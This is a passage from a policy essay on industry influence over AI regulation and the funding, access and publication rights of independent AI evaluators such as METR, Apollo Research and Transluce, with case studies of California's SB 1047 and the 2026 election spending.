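The most common categories were influence on public debate and evasion of the law. The most common types of evasion were disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%), which covered disputes over privacy, copyright and competition. A company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily captured anyone. If it had captured the lawmakers, it would have less need to break the law. Weak enforcement could be a sign of capture, but then the evidence has to be about whoever enforces the law.

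Most of the other labels describe attempts at influence, and a company can lobby, hype its product or complain of unfair treatment and get nothing for it. "Government adopting industry framing" comes closer to describing success, though a minister may talk about competitiveness because voters want jobs. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results can't show any effect on regulation. They still conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, which goes well beyond what a count of mechanisms in the news can support.

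Their laboratory's funders include the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and another part of the Omidyar group, all of which support work critical of technology companies. The taxonomy is still a useful list of places to look. A follow-up could record what the company asked for in each case, along with the wording of the draft rule before the request and the wording of the final rule.

### A worked case: California's SB 1047

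SB 1047 allows that kind of comparison. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

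| Party | Position | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's political arm | Co-sponsored the bill | Its director had co-founded a company that might have sold audits |
| Encode | Co-sponsored the bill | Campaigns for AI regulation |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | Opposed it | Would have had to comply |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Opposed it | Invests in start-ups that build on large open models |
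| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Would have had to comply |
| Elon Musk | Supported it | His company xAI would have had to comply |

The costs would have fallen mainly on a few rich developers. Start-ups worried that Meta might stop giving its models away if it could be sued over what others did with them.

Anthropic objected to the early version of the bill in July. It wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to rely more on penalties after a disaster than on enforcement beforehand. Wiener made several of the changes it asked for. In August the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as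 dangerous.

Carpenter and Moss would first ask for a definition of the public interest that someone could prove wrong. One candidate is that developers of the most powerful models should have to prove to an outsider that they follow their own safety plans. By that definition, the veto moved policy away from the public interest and towards what OpenAI, Google and Meta had openly pushed for. It is harder to say whether they caused the veto, because Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom gave a reason that a governor without ties to the industry might have given. Capture by the bill's opponents is therefore plausible but unproven.

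The amendments are better evidence of a company's influence, because Anthropic asked in writing for specific changes and lawmakers then changed the text. But lawmakers often amend bills to win support. To call this capture, an accuser would have to show that the original version would have served the public better, which is doubtful if it had even less chance of becoming law.

The case counts against the theory that safety groups serve the AI industry. These groups sponsored a bill that three of the largest developers fought, and Anthropic didn't support it until Wiener had softened it. But Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had a conflict of interest because he owned a stake in Gray Swan, a testing company he had co-founded. He gave up the stake that July after critics pointed out the conflict.

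Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, fits the theory better. It dropped the outside audits and instead makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The safety groups and Anthropic agreed on this bill, and Anthropic could comply with relatively little extra work because it already published a safety plan. The groups may have lowered their demands to suit the company, but Newsom's veto of the earlier bill was reason enough to lower them. The law also exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties, whereas a licence of the kind Stigler described would have made it harder for smaller firms to compete.

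Anthropic (2026) has since said that transparency alone is not enough and that governments need a way to slow or block dangerous models. A bill giving a government that power over Anthropic's next release would be a harder test of its position than SB 53 was.

### The money in the 2026 elections

AI interests also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, through two kinds of organisation. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertisements but must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) non-profit can keep its donors secret, but elections can't be its main activity. People call political spending by such non-profits "dark money".

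Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the elections. The Center campaigns for limits on political spending. Its total combines money from donors with opposing aims, as *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) shows. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

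| Group | Known money | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; large gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Passed over $30 million through new Delaware companies |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future | Any other donors |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $40 million from Anthropic, with restrictions; $1 million from Dario Amodei | Most donors to the non-profit |
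| Innovation Council Action | None disclosed | Its donors |

For part of the year, the safety side was the less open of the two main networks about its donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. At that point, Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors. Transformer's main funder supports AI safety groups, so Transformer was criticizing its own side.

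However, Leading the Future's records are less helpful than they look. Brockman donates personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity. The Intercept reported the payments through Delaware companies in October, and a watchdog says those payments break disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

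Innovation Council Action supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and says it plans to spend $100 million. Two of its three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, which David Sacks founded (Hashim 2026, *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*). Sacks accuses effective altruist billionaires of manufacturing public opinion. By the same standard, his firm's links to Innovation Council Action, whose donors are secret, deserve attention.

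Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The company forbade the group to spend the first gift on campaign advertisements, but newspapers assumed that the gift would pay for them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. Until then, the newspapers' mistake had made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was.

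Even with the restriction, the gift can affect elections. Lawyers usually interpret the rule on 501(c)(4) groups as letting them spend less than half their money on elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on candidates and stay within the limit. It seems to have those donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) appeared three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, so at least $60 million of that total came from other donors. Amodei's personal donation carried no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

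Education can also be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action said in an advertisement that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the advertisement may count as education.

### What the spending bought

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives an earlier total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, although his supporters had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat probably did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposes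 regulation.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future's largest bet on such a race, $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may have been too quick to dismiss it. Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of building a huge fund and punishing candidates who favoured regulation. If the method works, its main effect is on politicians who see what happened to Bores and decide not to write a bill. Election results can't show that effect, but someone could compare how many AI bills state legislators introduced before and after the New York primary, separating legislators who planned to run for Congress from those who didn't.

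The advertisements revealed little about what the donors wanted. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentioned AI policy, so a win for either candidate wouldn't show that voters shared the donors' views on it.

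### Who attacks safety advocates

Accusations about funding have themselves become a campaign tactic. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence operation. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts with help from AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and criticising METR. He found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, a16z, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

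Johnston is far from neutral, since he runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed, and campaigns for the kind of oversight these accounts oppose. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the safety side's message, and that some of the busiest critics have no known link to the industry.

His method can show who took part but not whether anyone organised them. He searched for posts that made these attacks, so he was bound to find accounts that made them often. The attacks rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, but they would also have risen if the critics had reacted independently to the same news. A similar search for posts praising Coxon might well have found a cluster of safety groups and their grantees. Evidence of coordination would have to include payments, instructions or shared drafts.

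The Midas Project came closer to that in November. Its news site, Model Republic, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

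## Safeguards for independence and what they cost

### Disclosure

The influencers who promoted chip sales to China could have told their readers who was paying them. Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard against hidden influence, and the others depend on it. If an organisation keeps its donors secret, outsiders cannot check whether it turns away the donors it promises to refuse.

Academics sometimes fail to disclose too. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, arguing that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to strict rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article left out. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai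 and World Labs. Since October 2024 the article has carried a note that several authors have "unlisted affiliations", but it doesn't name them or the companies. The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in it, since they want more regulation sooner. But the article was advice to policymakers, who might have read it differently if they had known that AI rules could affect some of its authors' businesses.

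Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other volunteers, who had examined the jar closely, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some of the advisers. The other advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the experimenters told some of the guessers about this incentive.

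Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses worse and earned the advisers more money. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the discount, and that they may feel less obliged to be fair once the other person has been warned.

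A researcher has more to lose than a volunteer in the coin experiment, because other researchers can check a published paper and remember a bad one. The experiment applies better when readers have to trust an expert who has seen something they can't, such as an evaluator of an unreleased model. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same team, found that people discounted biased advice more successfully when they saw it beside unbiased advice. For AI models, that would mean having a second evaluator with a different funder.

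Disclosure does not change which researchers get funded. A field could lose its critics for lack of funding even if every researcher in it listed every grant.

### Refusing donors

METR's rule on donations has become much stricter since 2025. That year its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR would accept gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR had told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. In *Why donate?*, METR now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies. This probably also covers gifts that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund.

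A company can't threaten to withdraw money that METR never took. But the rule does not cover outside investors such as Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR. The rule also does little to prevent a shared outlook, since METR's staff can refuse a donation from an Anthropic employee and still socialise with them.

Refusing money makes it harder to hire. Barnes explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at AI companies, so it has to compete with those companies' soaring pay. METR can probably afford its rule because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but a new evaluator that few donors have heard of may not be able to.

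Epoch AI has had contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. Full editorial independence is one of six things it considers when choosing a partner. Editorial independence would not have prevented the dispute over FrontierMath, which was about OpenAI's secrecy and its access to the problems.

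Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, goes further and argues that evaluators should normally be paid. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks for a market-rate fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules block the crudest kind of bribe, but a client can still decide not to hire the evaluator again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million contract has an 80% chance of renewal after a mild report and a 40% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $400,000 in expected income, even though the fee for the first job was fixed.

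In March 2026 Transformer found that three other groups, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from AI companies' employees. They may still turn such gifts down, but without a published policy, outsiders can't check whether they follow one.

### Capping one funder's share

An organisation that refuses company money may end up depending on one foundation. A cap on any one funder's share is meant to prevent that, but it could cost a group like Epoch AI much of its funding. The amounts in Epoch's donor list total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because the list leaves out small gifts, the size of one grant and income from company contracts.

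Under a 50% cap, Epoch could have accepted only about $2.2 million from Coefficient Giving, the same amount that everyone else on the list gave combined. Its donations would have come to $4.4 million, less than a tenth of what it received. An organisation in that position might look for company contracts to make up the difference, and so depend less on one foundation and more on the industry.

Conferences can raise their fees to replace sponsorship. But to replace its sponsors' money in 2022 without cutting spending, FAccT would have had to almost triple its income from registration, and the higher fees would have kept out some of the activists and students its critics wanted there.

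A cap also gives little protection when many small donors follow the same adviser.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several donors and lets someone else choose the recipients, so no donor can punish a recipient by cancelling a grant. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said that pooled or government money would be better and that neither system exists yet.

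Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month after that announcement, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its evaluation division might depend on them.

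If five AI companies each put $20 million a year into a fund for evaluators, no single company could cut off an evaluator that embarrassed it, but any of them could still leave and reduce the fund's annual income by a fifth. A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing their contributions.

The fund's managers would still have to choose whom to pay, so selection would continue with different people in charge. They may also know the applicants well. The Long-Term Future Fund is a pooled fund run by effective altruists. *Request for Feedback*, a draft of its conflict policy, proposed that relatively few conflicts should stop a grant or make a manager step aside entirely. One was a current or recent romantic relationship with an applicant. For most other conflicts, the managers would rely on openness.

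Pooling can also make money harder to trace. METR accepts grants from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund without naming METR, the gift might not count as made "at the direction of" the employee. METR could close this gap by asking the funds to keep such gifts separate.

### Public money

AI companies cannot cancel a government grant. METR has funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office. Epoch AI has worked for both the European AI Office and a British government department.

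An evaluator with a government contract may hesitate to criticise that government's AI systems, or to publish a warning that would embarrass a minister who has just promised investment in AI. A new government can also end the programme, as President Trump ended the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order. Public money therefore protects evaluators well against pressure from a company, but poorly when the company and the government want the same thing. Funding from several governments would help, though few evaluators are well enough known to get it.

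### Recusal

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Apollo Research applies it to anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to list close friends, partners, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year.

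METR's "reasonable person" test, which Bak-Coleman borrowed, is broader. Staff write down any potential conflict and what the people involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether an outsider who knew all this would trust the assessment less. The test covers money, but also friendships and past romances, which most donation rules miss. Its weakness is that METR's own staff judge what a reasonable person would think. METR could instead show a sample of real cases to outsiders, such as accountants or bank supervisors, and see whether they agree with the staff.

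Gyges thinks METR would fail under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. If METR required staff with any such tie to step aside, it might lose some of the people who best understand the models. Recusal also works only for individuals, because if a whole organisation depends on one company, nobody is left to take over.

### The right to publish

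A contractual right to publish protects an evaluator from the most direct pressure, a company's order to drop or change a finding. Such rights used to be weak. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. But METR kept control of the text, and the companies' approval was not required for the draft it sent them a week before publication.

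In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter set out conditions for this work. The Forum's members include organisations that hope to be chosen for it, so they have a stake in who counts as independent. The Forum has also published a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its terms at OpenAI.

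The October and November agreements differ considerably. Details of the OpenAI agreements come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | A team on site for six weeks | Six people for four months |
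| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other terms on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

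Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, so giving up the veto is a real concession. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treats it as the main news. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. A company can also still achieve much of what a veto does by letting an evaluator publish its conclusion while redacting the evidence for it. Most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment was redacted. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

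An evaluator who has read the unredacted report can also say whether the company had good reasons for the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

At OpenAI, the limits on publishing apply to the subjects outsiders know least about. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. It could, however, tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo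 would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but if it is right, Transluce can't publish on the models that matter most.

Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. The foundation is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so reporting to the committee is no substitute for publishing the findings. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks protects users while engineers fix a security flaw, but it could also hold back an unfavorable report until after a model's launch.

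Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. He is less sure about the fourth partner, Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

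### Depending on access without taking money

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI still pays for computing, provides equipment and a workspace, approves the people Transluce sends, and decides on requests for more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes similar equipment and office space for METR's team at Anthropic.

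Access to models and free computing can matter as much as a grant. An evaluator attracts donors and recruits because it knows things about AI models that other people don't, and it may lose both if a company shuts it out. Free computing also saves money. Suppose an evaluator gets $20 million a year from donors and uses $5 million worth of free model access. If the companies began to charge, it would have to raise 25% more or do less research.

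OpenAI also has a say in which Transluce staff take part, because it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are all good reasons to reject someone, but they could also be excuses for keeping out a known critic. Publishing the number of rejections and the reason for each, without names, would make such excuses harder to use.

An evaluator that works with several companies reduces the damage any one of them can do to it. Tests that outsiders can repeat on released models also help, because nobody needs a company's invitation to run them. Neither safeguard stops a company from removing an evaluator who works inside it. Amodei compared these embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a harsh report. Only a law could give evaluators the same protection, and the government that enforced it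 would then have some power over them.

### A checklist, applied to METR

Seven questions cover most of what an outsider needs to know about one organisation. METR publishes enough to answer many of them.

1. Who pays for it, and how much? METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but gives no amounts. Coefficient Giving isn't among the names, although its money reached METR through a RAND programme. METR's confidentiality policy, described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), covers information about funding, so some of it may be secret.
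2. Do the payers gain or lose from its findings? METR takes nothing from AI companies and now nothing from leading companies' employees. Some of its money comes through funds whose donors own AI shares.
3. Could it survive losing its largest funder? Nobody outside can tell without the amounts. The $71 million in new commitments suggests that it could for a while, unless most of that came from one donor.
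4. What does it need from the companies besides money? It needs access and a significant amount of free computing. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it doesn't rely on a single company, but any of them could end the arrangement.
5. Who controls what it publishes? METR writes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can no longer veto them. Anthropic can still remove evidence, and METR can say when this affects a finding.
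6. How does it handle personal ties? It applies the reasonable-person test and promises to disclose any conflict it can't resolve, but METR itself decides which ties matter.
7. Has it published findings that hurt a company it depends on? It has criticised Anthropic's methods severely, while agreeing that the overall risk was low.

The answers also have to fit the job the organisation claims to do. In an older forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not intend to present its work as auditing or as meaningful oversight. Amodei's proposal would give embedded evaluators such as METR the job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. METR was independent enough for the modest job it once described, but checking a company's promises on the public's behalf requires more independence. The most useful additional disclosures would be the size of each large donation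 and the market value of the computing METR gets from each company, neither of which would reveal anything about how to build an AI model.
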